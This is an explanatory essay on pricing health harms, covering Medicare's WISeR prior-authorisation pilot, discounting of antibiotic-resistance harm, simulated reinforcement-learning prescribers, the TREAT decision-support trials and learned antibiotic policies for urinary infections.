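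CMS argues that much of the care it targets does patients little good. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites an estimate that waste makes up 25% of American health spending, and another that traditional Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also cites an evaluation of an earlier approval scheme for regular ambulance trips, which found that the scheme did not increase emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. Spending on skin substitutes gives the argument some support. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, the health research organisation KFF found that they accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on the listed services in 2024. KFF also found that their average cost per service had risen from about $2,300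 to $21,200 in five years.

If CMS is right about a particular service, it does not need the argument from displaced care. When *h* is zero or negative, refusing the treatment is right even at φ = 0, because the patient loses nothing. The condition matters when the refused care would have helped, and in those cases it looks weak. Traditional Medicare pays every claim that meets its coverage rules and has no fixed treatment budget to divide among patients, so refusing one injection does not free up an injection for somebody else. CMS aims, among other things, to focus spending on services that improve patients' well-being, but its payment rules determine only what the companies earn and do not direct the remainder to other patients.

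The companies' share reduces φ further. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from a campaigner against the programme, puts this share at up to 25% of the savings from each denial. At that rate, φ could not exceed 0.75 even if every remaining dollar went to patient care. The same account says CMS's actuary warned that companies would have an incentive to deny as many claims as possible. CMS's audits and its rule on appeals weaken that incentive, but a company still earns the same amount from an unchallenged denial that no audit catches, whether the treatment was useless or valuable.

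A request can also fail for reasons unrelated to its medical value. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* notes that payments can break Medicare's rules because of administrative errors such as insufficient documentation. A reviewer who refuses a badly documented injection saves money, but the missing form is weak evidence of how much the injection would have helped.

The first months went badly. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. CMS told the Washington company that its pattern of denials raised questions, and the Ohio company had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed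 start. Cohen (2026), writing for the campaign group that sued to obtain the records, says in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that they also contain reports of harm to patients. But Hanson says the letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed.

Delay harms patients even when Medicare eventually approves the procedure. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. The hospitals are not neutral, since they lose income when Medicare refuses a claim. But if pain lowers a patient's quality of life by 0.3, she loses 0.025 QALYs by waiting an extra month, and the delay saves almost nothing because Medicare still pays for the procedure. The hospitals also reported hiring staff to handle the paperwork, which uses resources that could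 have gone to patients.

Congress has debated WISeR but has not stopped it. Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reports that the Senate voted along party lines in July to keep the programme. A committee of the Republican-led House had approved a ban on funding it a month earlier, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that has left the programme running expires on 11 December 2026.

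Use of the listed services has fallen in the six states. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett that compared these states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. Relative to the other states, visits for spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and visits for the other listed services by 19.5%. Neprash says the study cannot yet be used to determine whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, so *h* remains unknown.

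The study offers a hint about φ. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the researchers saw no significant change in the use of services that did not need approval. If the money or the doctors' time had quickly gone to other Medicare patients, some other kind of care should have increased. So far there is no sign that patients who went without an injection freed up care for anyone else, though six months is a short time and an increase spread thinly over thousands of services would be hard to detect.

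## Delay: discounting, recovery and learning from late consequences

A patient who loses a hospital bed to someone else loses it the same night, but a resistant strain can harm people for decades. Pricing that harm therefore requires adding up losses that occur at different times.

Suppose that one course of an antibiotic costs other people *h* QALYs a year at first, and that this yearly harm fades at a rate *g* as the resistant bacteria die out. Suppose also that society discounts later health at a rate *r*, which means counting a QALY slightly less for each year of delay. The total, which economists call the present value, is

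$$\int_0^\infty h\,e^{-gt}\,e^{-rt}\,dt=\frac{h}{r+g}.$$

| How fast the harm fades | Time for the harm to halve | Present value at *r* = 3.5% | Present value at *r* = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 3.5 years | 4.3*h* | 4.7*h* |
| 1% a year | 69 years | 22*h* | 40*h* |

Whether a harm is reversible can matter much more than the discount rate. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the price of a harm that fades by 1% a year is five times that of an otherwise identical harm that fades by 20% a year. Cutting the discount rate to 1.5% raises the price of the slow-fading harm by 80%, but that of the fast-fading one by only 9%.

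In the urinary infection example, the broad drug is better if its extra harm to others is below 0.0013 QALYs. If that extra harm is 0.0001 QALYs in the first year (an invented figure), the total is 0.0004 or 0.0005 QALYs with fast fading and 0.0022 or 0.0040 with slow fading, depending on the discount rate. At either rate, the broad drug is better with fast fading and worse with slow fading, so the choice depends on *g*, which the field studies leave uncertain.

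Most published prices per course are calculated by dividing one year's damage by one year's use, so they don't discount later infections. That year's damage includes the remaining harm from all earlier courses. If damage is proportional to use and use has been constant for eighty years, the division gives 5*h* when harm fades at 20% a year, close to the discounted figure of 4.3*h*. When harm fades at 1% a year, it gives 55*h*, two and a half times the discounted figure of 22*h*.

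If resistant bacteria spread instead of dying out, *g* is negative. If the harm also grows faster than the discount rate, *h*/(*r* + *g*) is negative, and software using the formula would count resistance as a benefit. *R*/(1 − *R*) produces the same error in a growing epidemic. Resistance cannot rise above 100%, so the designer has to model where the growth stops.

### Should later patients count for less?

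Discounted at 3.5% a year, a death forty years from now counts about a quarter as much as a death today, and at 1.5% it counts 55% as much. An objection to discounting is that people who die in forty years lose just as much as people who die now. Parfit rejected discounting for the mere passage of time in *Reasons and Persons*, which also discusses tiny contributions to large harms.

The usual defence of discounting future health is that money not spent now can be invested. Suppose a health service can earn 3.5% a year on its savings and can always produce a QALY for £13,000. It could buy one QALY today, or wait a year and buy 1.035. If it counted later QALYs in full, it would always do better by waiting, and it would never treat anyone. But if the cost of producing a QALY rises by 2% a year, then after a year the £13,000 has grown to £13,455 and a QALY costs £13,260, so waiting yields only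 about 1.015 QALYs. The right discount rate for health is then about 1.5%. People who disagree about the rate may therefore be disagreeing about how fast the cost of producing a QALY will rise, which is a question of fact.

This argument assumes that somebody saves the money. When a doctor prescribes the broad drug, nobody sets up a fund for the patients who will get resistant infections in 2060, so those patients are harmed and receive nothing in return. A defender of discounting can reply that anyone who wants to help them should do it in the cheapest way, which might be to pay for new drugs instead of withholding old ones.

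Some of the harm may also never happen, because a new drug or vaccine could make today's resistance irrelevant. If the chance of this is 3% each year, adding it to *r* + *g* in the formula reduces the nearly permanent harm from 22*h* to 13*h*, or from 40*h* to 18*h*. Even someone who thinks all patients count equally whenever they live can accept this adjustment.

In England, NICE's 2022 methods manual discounts both costs and health effects at 3.5% a year, but permits 1.5% in limited cases where a treatment's benefits last a very long time. Jia and Ma leave discounting out of their two-period model of resistance, noting that it would only multiply the future cost by a constant. With more periods, the effect of discounting also depends on how long the harm lasts.

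### Effectiveness as a resource that may not renew

How long the harm lasts depends partly on how doctors go on using the drug. Economists study this by treating a drug's effectiveness as a natural resource. Laxminarayan and Brown (2000), in *Economics of Antibiotic Resistance*, compare it to ore in a mine, which declines in quality as miners dig. If *E* is the share of infections that the drug can still cure, and *f* is the share of infected patients who receive it, their model gives

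$$\frac{dE}{dt}=-f\,E(1-E).$$

The unit of time here is the average length of a successfully treated infection. Effectiveness falls slowly at first, because few people carry a resistant strain, and fastest when half of infections are resistant. It falls slowly again near the end, when little effectiveness remains.

The future harm from treating slightly more patients is μ*E*(1 − *E*), where *E* is the drug's effectiveness and μ is its shadow price, meaning the future benefit lost if *E* falls by one unit. For a given μ, this harm is 25 times as high when 50% of infections are resistant as when 1% are. It is the same at 10% and 90% resistance, though at 10% the drug cures nine times as many of the patients who take it. The shadow price also changes as the drug loses effectiveness, so a charge that was correct when engineers installed the software will become wrong.

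Laxminarayan and Brown assume that lost effectiveness never returns. It might return if resistance has a "fitness cost", which means that resistant bacteria do worse than others when nobody is using the drug. For example, they may have to spend resources on a thicker cell wall. Some studies have found such a cost, while others have found that resistant strains lose the handicap and stay resistant. Laxminarayan (2001), in *Bacterial Resistance and the Optimal Use of Antibiotics*, adds a recovery rate *q*:

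$$\frac{dE}{dt}=-(f-q)\,E(1-E).$$

If *q* = 0.1 and every infected patient gets the drug, its effectiveness *E* falls nine times as fast as it would recover if nobody got the drug. If exactly 10% of patients get it, the effects of use and recovery cancel out and *E* stays constant.

At that steady level, any further loss of effectiveness is permanent, because continuing use absorbs all the recovery. Laxminarayan's shadow price there is

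$$\mu=\frac{b\,f\,I}{r},$$

where *b* is the benefit of one successful treatment and *I* is the share of the population infected. This is the formula *h*/(*r* + *g*) with *g* = 0, and cutting the discount rate from 3.5% to 1.5% multiplies it by 2.3. A drug that would recover if doctors stopped using it can therefore still need the price of a permanent harm, because they won't stop.

The two models also differ on whether doctors need a charge to choose correctly between drugs. If two drugs differ only in their levels of resistance, the best policy in Laxminarayan and Brown's model is to use the more effective one until both are equally effective, and then to use both. Each patient would choose the more effective drug anyway, so no charge is needed. In Laxminarayan's model, doctors should start with the drug that has the smaller product of recovery rate and resistance.

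Suppose 20% of infections resist the first drug, which recovers at 1% a year, and 10% resist the second, which recovers at 3%. Multiplying resistance by recovery rate gives 0.002 for the first drug and 0.003 for the second, so doctors should start with the first, even though it fails twice as often, because the second is more worth saving. Few patients would agree to that unless something in the clinical objective required it. The derivation holds only if drugs recover more slowly than the discount rate, or if resistance to the drug held in reserve is still low.

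### Why outcomes teach the cure and miss the harm

A designer who cannot estimate *h* or *g* could try to have software learn them from experience, but the software would face the same obstacle as a doctor. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. An agent that prescribes would see the cure within days, but the resistance would appear years later in other people, mixed with the effects of everyone else's prescribing.

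A hypothetical town uses 100,000 antibiotic courses a year, and 10% of its infections are resistant. If a clinic avoided 1,000 of those courses, resistance would fall by only 0.16 percentage points, even at an elasticity of 1.6, the high value implied by the Denver data. Detecting that fall reliably would take about 550,000 laboratory cultures before the change and as many after it, and a 1% rise in prescribing elsewhere would cancel the effect.

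The agent's discount factor can also give delayed harms too little weight. Engineers usually multiply rewards by this factor for each step of delay, and 0.99 is a common choice. If each step is a day, a harm one year away counts for 2.6% of its size, and a harm two years away for almost nothing. Matching an annual discount rate of 3.5% would require a daily factor of about 0.9999.

### A simulated town with one prescriber

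A simulation avoids some of these problems because its designer decides how resistance behaves and can run decades of prescribing in a short time. *abx_amr_simulator* (Lee and Blumberg, 2026) describes a software package for running such simulations. At each step, the software generates patients who may or may not have a bacterial infection and who differ in their chance of recovering untreated and in how much they could gain or lose from treatment. The prescribing agent receives an estimate of each patient's probability of infection, but never the truth, and chooses an antibiotic or no treatment.

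Lee and Blumberg model resistance to each drug as a leaky balloon. Each prescription adds pressure, which slowly leaks out, and an S-shaped curve converts the pressure into the probability that a new infection is resistant. The leak has the same function as *g*. In their simulator, resistance always recedes when use stops, though they plan to add irreversible resistance. Users can make the resistance data noisy, biased or out of date, as real hospital data often are.

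The agent's reward at each step is

$$R=(1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{individual}}+\lambda\,R_{\text{community}}.$$

The individual term measures how current patients fare. The community term is higher when resistance is lower, though resistance also reduces later patients' individual scores. The user can set λ to any value from 0 to 1.

λ is a mixing share and not a price, so its meaning depends on the scales of the two terms. Suppose that a cure scores 1 and each percentage point of resistance takes 0.01 off the community score. At λ = 0.2, an extra point of resistance offsets 0.01 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.0025 cures per patient, or one cure in every 400 patients. If the designers rescore a cure as 0.02 QALYs and leave λ alone, the same point of resistance offsets one cure in every eight patients, a price fifty times as high. Nor does the price rise in step with λ. Moving λ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the price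 ninefold. A hospital that copied another's λ without copying its scales could therefore adopt a completely different policy.

Lee and Blumberg's paper presents the software and draws no conclusion about prescribing. *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship*, a draft by the simulator's developers dated May 2026, reports results for trained agents. It compares them with a fixed rule that gives each patient the drug with the highest expected benefit for that patient, or no drug if no drug has a positive expected benefit.

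Agents that chose a drug directly learned good policies only when there was a single antibiotic. More successful agents chose among 9 or 15 prescribing rules the researchers had written by hand. With two drugs and perfect information, these agents had a median total score of −95.5, compared with −123.8 for the fixed rule. Updating the resistance data only once every 90 steps, and adding noise and bias, lowered the agents' score to −102.7. When the researchers also degraded the information about patients and raised the number of patients per step from one to ten, the fixed rule drove resistance towards 100%, while the agents kept resistance low and cured more people.

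λ was zero in every experiment, so the agents preserved the drugs without any penalty for resistance. They could do so because the simulator has only one prescriber, who treats every patient, now and later. All the harm from a prescription eventually lowers that prescriber's own score, so none of it is external. If a clinic writes 1% of a town's prescriptions, roughly 1% of the harm would fall on its own patients, and with λ at zero it would ignore the rest. The agents also practised over many simulated runs in which resistance always followed the same rules.

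The fixed rule was a weak comparison because it ignored future effects. The researchers did not test a fixed rule with a penalty weight, but they did test it with the differences in risk between patients exaggerated. This improved the rule enough to close 62% to 71% of the gap between it and the agents that had accurate information. They suspect the exaggeration made low-risk patients look even less likely to have an infection, so the rule treated fewer of them. A penalty weight would have a similar effect by design, so adding one might achieve much of what the agents gained from training.

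## An advice system that charged each antibiotic for future resistance

Doctors have tried a penalty for resistance on real patients. TREAT, a computer program built in the early 2000s, advises on empirical treatment for hospital patients who may have a bacterial infection. Its designers included the Israeli physicians Leonard Leibovici and Mical Paul and the Danish researcher Steen Andreassen. In *How do you choose antibiotic treatment?*, Leibovici, Shraga and Andreassen (1999) had argued that doctors should compare the benefits and detriments of each antibiotic. Their example was a patient with urosepsis, a urinary infection that has led to dangerous illness throughout the body. A prototype for the same illness was built from the records of 491 cases. It weighed the life-years a drug would save against its price, its side effects and an "ecological cost" for the resistance it would encourage.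 TREAT kept the ecological cost and extended the method to other infections.

### From symptoms to a ranked list

TREAT first estimates how likely the patient is to have a bacterial infection, using a causal probabilistic network, also called a Bayesian network. Each node in the network is a fact about the patient, such as an infection, a fever or a blood result, and the links give the probability that one causes another. As Uhrenholt (2024), in *TREAT Essential til udarbejdelse af behandlingsplaner i en akutmodtagelse*, explains in a master's thesis on the current version, the program works backwards through these links from what doctors observe to the probable cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of patients on a ward have a bacterial infection, and that fever occurs in 70% of them and 30% of the others. Among patients with a fever, the probability of infection is then

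$$\frac{0.3\times0.7}{0.3\times0.7+0.7\times0.3}=50\%.$$

The network also estimates which microbe is responsible and which drugs would kill it. If *E. coli* causes half of infections and a drug works against 70% of those and 90% of the rest, the drug's coverage is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 80%.

TREAT then scores each treatment. The benefits are a higher chance of being alive after 30 days and a shorter hospital stay. The costs are the price of the drug, its side effects and the ecological cost. Uhrenholt gives the example of aminoglycosides, which can cause serious side effects in patients with kidney disease, so the program recommends other antibiotics for them. Since the costs are in money, the benefits have to be in money too, and the score is in outline

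$$V_S\,\Delta S(a)+V_D\,\Delta D(a)-C_{\text{drug}}(a)-C_{\text{side}}(a)-C_{\text{eco}}(a).$$

Here Δ*S* is the gain in survival probability, Δ*D* is the number of hospital days saved, and *V_S* and *V_D* are their monetary values. Giving no antibiotic is also an option and scores zero.

The effect of the ecological cost depends on how ill the patient is likely to be. In an invented example, a drug that kills the microbe raises 30-day survival by four percentage points, and survival is worth €100,000. The narrow drug has 80% coverage and an ecological cost of €150, while the broad drug has 92% coverage and an ecological cost of €500. The other terms are too small to matter.

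| Probability of bacterial infection | Score of narrow drug | Score of broad drug | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −€54 | −€390 | no antibiotic |
| 50% | €1,450 | €1,340 | narrow drug |
| 90% | €2,730 | €2,812 | broad drug |

The same two charges therefore lead to three different recommendations, which a charge set in points of coverage could not do.

### What the ecological cost contains

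The ecological cost has three parts: resistance in the patient's own later infections, the drug's loss of effectiveness in the hospital department where she is staying, and a surcharge on last-resort drugs.

Only the second and third parts are external harms. The first belongs in *B(a)*, although moving it there would not change the ranking. The second and third may overlap, since a last-resort drug that fails in the department could incur both charges. The department is also a narrow boundary for measuring resistance, which spreads through towns and nursing homes. The surcharge may partly make up for this, but only for last-resort drugs.

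The designers still set a high price on future resistance. In hospital wards where doctors had no access to TREAT, the ecological cost of their prescriptions averaged €499 per patient, compared with €38 for direct costs. Ecological cost made up about 80% of the total cost that the program assigned to antibiotics, so the ranking depended far more on the designers' estimate of future resistance than on direct costs.

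That €499 is around forty times the American estimates of $13 per course. At €50,000 per QALY it equals 0.01 QALYs, or more than three days of full health, while the death figures for the United States and Thailand gave 0.00024 and 0.0024 QALYs per course. Some of the difference could be real, because hospital patients often take stronger drugs and are close to other vulnerable people, and because the €499 includes harm to the patient herself. In the invented example, making both charges forty times smaller would lower the probability of infection above which the broad drug is the best choice from 73% to about 2%.

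### The trial in fifteen wards

Paul, Andreassen and colleagues reported two tests of TREAT in 2006, both in Israel, Italy and Germany. They first compared its advice with what doctors had prescribed for 1,203 patients. Treatment counted as appropriate if the drug turned out to be active against the patient's microbe, so researchers could judge it only when the laboratory had identified one. TREAT's advice was appropriate in 70% of cases and the doctors' prescriptions in 57%. TREAT's advice also involved a narrower range of drugs and lower costs, mainly because the ecological cost was lower.

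The second test was a randomised trial with 2,326 patients in 15 wards. The researchers randomised whole wards because doctors who learned from the program might also have treated control patients differently. In the intervention wards, doctors looked at TREAT's recommendations when starting treatment but made the final choice themselves. Treatment was appropriate for 73% of patients in the intervention wards and 64% in the control wards.

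This difference is less certain than the number of patients suggests. Patients on the same ward share doctors and habits, so 2,326 patients on fifteen wards provide much less information than 2,326 unrelated patients would. After adjustment for this clustering, the odds ratio was 1.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 2.29. If the control rate is 64%, that interval corresponds to a rate between 63% and 80% in the intervention wards. The adjusted interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, although *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT* (Leibovici, Kariv and Paul, 2013) describes the improvement as significant.

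Mortality at 30 days did not differ significantly. Leibovici, Kariv and Paul later followed the 1,683 patients from one hospital, Beilinson in Israel, for six months. Survival was 74% in the intervention wards and 71% in the control wards (P = 0.2). By a rough calculation that ignores clustering, true survival in the intervention wards could be anywhere from one percentage point worse to seven points better. They also found that survival was 77% among patients whose doctors had followed the advice, compared with 71% among control patients (P = 0.04). This second comparison was not randomised, and doctors may have followed the program more often when the patient was less ill or the diagnosis was clearer.

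The ecological cost was 12% lower in the intervention wards, a saving of about €60 per patient, or about ten hours of healthy life at €50,000 per QALY. The researchers did not observe this health gain. They calculated the saving by multiplying the drugs that doctors prescribed by the prices that TREAT's designers had chosen, which the program also uses to make its recommendations. If those prices are forty times too high, the saving is a quarter of an hour. The trial shows that a priced ranking can move doctors towards drugs with lower prices. It did not show that resistance fell, and a trial in 15 wards would have had little chance of detecting a change.

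Doctors often did not follow the advice, which limited what the program could achieve. In a later comparison at two Israeli hospitals, the ecological cost of TREAT's recommendations was 62% lower than that of doctors' prescriptions. The 12% difference in the trial is a better estimate of what a hospital would gain when doctors remain free to disagree.

### Fewer cephalosporins, more quinolones

In the intervention wards, doctors prescribed fewer broad-spectrum cephalosporins, and in Israel and Italy they prescribed more quinolones. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a course of quinolones costs others about twice as much as a course of cephalosporins, both in the United States and in Thailand. By these figures, replacing one cephalosporin course with one quinolone course would add about $9 of harm to others in either country, so a shift from cephalosporins to quinolones would count as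 a loss.

Kaier and Frank's German estimate of €15 per daily dose of a third-generation cephalosporin gives some support to TREAT's designers, because it comes from a hospital and is much higher than Shrestha and colleagues' price. But the Israeli neighbourhood study is evidence that quinolones harm people who have not taken them. None of this evidence compares cephalosporins with quinolones in the wards where the trial took place. A hospital installing the program would need to check the difference between the two families' prices as carefully as the overall price level.

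### Lower coverage in Denmark

TREAT's record was mixed in Denmark, where resistant bacteria are less common. In an early retrospective study of 161 patients at Hvidovre Hospital in Copenhagen, its recommendations had 86% coverage and the doctors' prescriptions 66%. A larger study of 511 patients on an acute medical ward, *Evaluation of the decision support system for antimicrobial treatment, TREAT* (2014), also compared the program with the hospital's guidelines, assuming that doctors used them in the best possible way:

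| Part of the study | TREAT | Doctors | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | 65% | 51% | 79% |
| Prospective | 68% | 62% | 77% |

The percentages are coverage among patients whose microbe the laboratory identified. TREAT's recommendations had a lower ecological cost than the guidelines, but they would have left more patients on a drug that did not work. Their ecological cost was also lower than that of the doctors' choices, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.247). Their direct costs were higher than both, so the ward would have paid more now to reduce a modelled harm later.

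The lower coverage may be an intended effect of the ecological cost, since a penalty on broad drugs is meant to reduce coverage somewhat when doing so poses little risk to the patient. The network's estimates of which bacteria were common on that ward may also have been wrong. Running the same cases with the ecological cost set to zero would help separate these explanations.

The Danish researchers found no difference in mortality or length of stay, but only 162 patients had an identified microbe. If a wrong first drug added four percentage points to the risk of death, as in the invented example, a 14-point drop in coverage would cause about one extra death per 180 such patients, which a study of this size could not detect. For patients with bacteria in the blood, who are most at risk from a wrong first drug, TREAT's coverage was no worse than the doctors'.

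### Adding a prediction of death

Some patients will soon die of another illness whether or not an antibiotic clears their infection. In *Choosing wisely antibiotic treatment to reduce futile therapy*, Paul and Eliakim Raz used records of 11,884 elderly inpatients to develop a score that predicts death within 30 days from causes other than infection. For patients with a short life expectancy, they used the score to reduce the survival benefit that TREAT assigns to an antibiotic.

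A short life expectancy reduces the benefit of an antibiotic but leaves its ecological cost unchanged, so the program recommends treatment for fewer patients. In the invented example, the narrow drug was worth €1,600 to a patient with a 50% probability of infection. If a short life expectancy reduced this to a twentieth, or €80, the benefit would be less than the ecological cost of €150 and the program would recommend no antibiotic.

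When Paul and Eliakim Raz tried this on 463 patients, the program restricted treatment for 46 of them. The mean ecological cost per patient was $920 for the doctors' prescriptions, $346 for TREAT's usual recommendations and $284 with the prediction added. If the whole $62 reduction in the mean came from those 46 patients, their ecological cost fell by about $620 each.

The score ranked patients well. It gave a patient who died of something other than infection within 30 days a higher risk than one who did not more than 80% of the time. That is useful for comparing groups, but the score is still wrong about many individuals, and an error could deny a patient an antibiotic that would have saved her.

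Infectious disease experts who reviewed the recommendations were more conservative than the program. Hospital staff told the researchers that doctors should use antibiotics as sparingly as invasive procedures at the end of life, yet 368 of 413 patients who died within 30 days had received antibiotics. Paul and Eliakim Raz call for a public debate on the question. TREAT's designers have also argued that the charge should not decide the treatment of severely ill patients.

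### Why doctors stopped using it

TREAT went into routine use in the medical departments of two Israeli hospitals, Beilinson in 2015 and Rambam in 2017. In *The impact of a decision support treatment for antibiotic decisions on appropriateness*, Leibovici, Paul and colleagues compared 1,735 patients before installation with 5,930 after it at Beilinson, and 492 with 302 at Rambam. They report that the rate of appropriate treatment improved by 24% to 51% and that the fatality rate fell by 12%. Doctors also used fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics and more narrow-spectrum ones.

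Leibovici, Paul and colleagues say no other programme to improve antibiotic use has shown such results. But the hospitals had no control wards this time, so new staff, different patients or other changes in care could explain part of the improvement. Doctors also used the system less and less, until they had almost stopped and the hospitals discontinued it, which makes it harder to credit the system with all the changes seen while it was installed. The project also set out to study resistance, but its published findings give no figure for it.

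The researchers explained the decline by practical problems with the system. Doctors had to enter data separately and could not prescribe from it, it did not help them choose a dose, and it felt slow. None of these explanations involved the ecological cost, so doctors may have been willing to accept a charge for resistance but not had time to open the program.

The Danish company TREAT Systems has developed a successor, TREAT Essential, that addresses some of these complaints. Uhrenholt, who wrote her thesis with the company, reports that the new system can take test results, vital signs and earlier prescriptions directly from the patient's electronic record. It still ranks treatments by weighing costs against benefits, and shows doctors the comparison. In May 2024 no emergency department was using it, though one in northern Denmark planned to.

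TREAT Essential's probabilities and decision points are adjusted for each hospital that installs it. Healthcare Denmark's *Unleashing the power of healthcare data* advertises that the system "can be tuned to reduce consumption of antibiotics". Local tuning makes sense because the harm from resistance varies from place to place, but two hospitals with the same software could give the same patient different drugs, and results from one may not apply to the other unless both disclose their settings.

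## Penalties and caps in learned treatment policies

TREAT's designers chose a charge for each drug and built it into the program. Boominathan and colleagues instead trained many treatment rules and left the hospital to pick one. Each rule uses a different value of ω, a single number that sets the balance between giving the patient a drug that works and sparing broad-spectrum drugs.

### What ω means

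For each patient and each drug, the reward is

$$r_\omega=\omega\,Y+(1-\omega)(1-C).$$

*Y* is 1 if the drug is active against the patient's bacteria and 0 if it is not. *C* is 1 for a broad-spectrum drug and 0 for a narrow one. When the doctor prescribes, nobody knows *Y* yet, so the software uses the predicted coverage instead. If *p_B* and *p_N* are the coverages of the broad and narrow drugs, the broad one scores ω*p_B* and the narrow one scores ω*p_N* + (1 − ω). The broad drug wins when

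$$p_B-p_N>\frac{1-\omega}{\omega}.$$

In the urinary infection example, the broad drug has a 12-point advantage, so the policy chooses it when ω is above about 0.893. It therefore chooses the broad drug at ω = 0.90 but not at ω = 0.85.

Few doctors would have an opinion on whether ω should be 0.88 or 0.92, but it is easy to convert ω into health. With the example's invented values, each point of coverage is worth about 0.00011 QALYs to a patient with a bladder infection:

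| ω | Extra coverage required | Equivalent charge per broad course, in QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 17.6 points | 0.0019 |
| 0.88 | 13.6 points | 0.0015 |
| 0.90 | 11.1 points | 0.0012 |
| 0.92 | 8.7 points | 0.0009 |
| 0.95 | 5.3 points | 0.0006 |
| 1 | none | 0 |

Boominathan and colleagues trained rules for values of ω between 0.85 and 1. If the narrow drug did no harm to others, ω would be about 0.98 using the American death figures (0.00024 QALYs per course) and about 0.82 using the Thai figures (0.0024 QALYs per course). The second value is below the lowest they tried.

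The rule takes no account of severity, so the last column of the table holds only for bladder infections.

### Three ways to train a rule

Testing a treatment rule on old records is usually difficult, because they contain only the outcomes of the treatments patients received. In this study, laboratories had tested every specimen against all four drugs, so the researchers could look up whether each alternative drug would have been active. They trained their rules on 11,865 specimens from 2007 to 2013 and tested them on 3,941 from 2014 to 2016.

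The first method caps broad-spectrum use. Software predicts each drug's probability of working and counts the drug as effective if that probability is above a cutoff. It then picks a narrow drug if any narrow drug passes, and nitrofurantoin if no drug passes. Boominathan and colleagues tried 1,331 combinations of cutoffs and, for each limit on broad-spectrum use, kept the combination with the highest coverage. The method is easy to explain to a doctor but discards information, because a drug that barely passes counts the same as one that is almost certain to work.

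The second method puts the predicted probabilities into the reward formula and picks the drug with the highest score. The third trains one model to choose the drug that earns the most reward, without predicting probabilities first. In simulated data where the outcomes were complicated but the best choice was simple, the third method did much better than the second. On the Boston specimens, all three performed about equally well.

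The third method can also learn to leave some decisions to the doctor. When it does, the software receives the reward for the doctor's choice plus a small bonus for not interfering. At ω = 0.92, a bonus of 0.05 means the software should step in only when its expected improvement over the doctor's choice is equivalent to at least 5.4 points of coverage. As the share of patients left to doctors rose from 45% to 85%, the software's advantage among the remaining patients grew from 2.0 to 3.1 points, but the improvement across all patients fell from 1.1 points to about 0.5. The bonus is a second weight that the hospital has to choose, and it can undo much of the benefit of the first.

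### Most of the gain came from one cheap switch

The table compares doctors with two rules from the third method. The last row shows a much simpler policy, whose results follow from the resistance rates in the same specimens.

| Policy | Patients on a drug that did not work | Patients on a broad drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Learned rule, broad use similar to doctors' | 8.9% | 30.4% |
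| Learned rule, almost no broad use | 10.7% | 0.9% |
| Nitrofurantoin for everyone | 11.0% | 0% |

Both learned rules beat the doctors on both counts. To choose between them, a hospital needs to estimate how much more harm a broad course does to other people than a narrow one. The first rule gives broad drugs to another 29.5% of patients compared with the second, and another 1.8% get a drug that works, so each extra success takes about sixteen more broad courses. In the running example, a working drug is worth about 0.011 QALYs more than a failing one. The first rule is therefore better only if the extra harm to others from each broad course is less than about 0.0007 QALYs. The American estimate is below that figure and the Thai estimate is above it.

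The last row shows that giving every patient nitrofurantoin would also have beaten the doctors on both measures, and would have come within 0.3 points of the learned rule that almost never used broad drugs. Doctors gave trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to 32.0% of patients, although 19.6% of infections were resistant to it. If a hospital had picked 30.4% of patients at random for ciprofloxacin and given nitrofurantoin to the rest, about 9.6% would have received a drug that did not work. More than two points of the first rule's three-point improvement over doctors therefore required no prediction about individual patients.

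The predictions were weak. Given one infection that a drug would treat and one that it would not, the models ranked the two correctly 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Doctors may also have avoided nitrofurantoin in some patients for good reasons, such as an allergy, that a comparison of laboratory results leaves out. The study is still good evidence that a hospital can greatly reduce broad prescribing without more treatment failures, at least where it stocks a narrow drug that works nearly as well.

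### Holding the mix of drugs fixed

Instead of choosing a weight, a policy can keep doctors' total use of each drug the same and change only which patients get which drug. Yelin, Snitser and colleagues (2019), in *Personal clinical history predicts antibiotic resistance of urinary tract infections*, used 711,099 positive urine cultures from members of an Israeli health fund to predict resistance to six common drugs. They based the predictions on each patient's age, sex, earlier cultures and past antibiotic purchases. Earlier cultures were especially informative. Patients whose previous infection had resisted a drug were typically more than three times as likely as other patients with a previous infection to have a resistant infection half a year later. According to *Antimicrobial resistance crisis*, a review, the algorithms reduced mismatched treatment from over 8% to below 6% in a one-year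 test on past records.

One version of the algorithm recommended broad drugs almost exclusively in Boston. Another version added a penalty to each drug's predicted resistance and picked the drug with the lowest total. When Boominathan and colleagues rebuilt this second version for comparison, they set the penalties by trial and error. They raised a drug's penalty if the software chose it more often than doctors had, and lowered it if the software chose it less often, until the counts matched. The resulting penalties are shadow prices, one for each drug's quota.

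These penalties reflect doctors' habits and do not measure harm to other people. Boston doctors used nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole about equally often, although resistance to the second was 8.6 percentage points higher. To reproduce that pattern, the software has to treat nitrofurantoin as roughly nine points worse than it is. In the comparison, this version left 10.6% of patients on a drug that did not work, a higher share than under the learned rules that used broad-spectrum drugs about as often.

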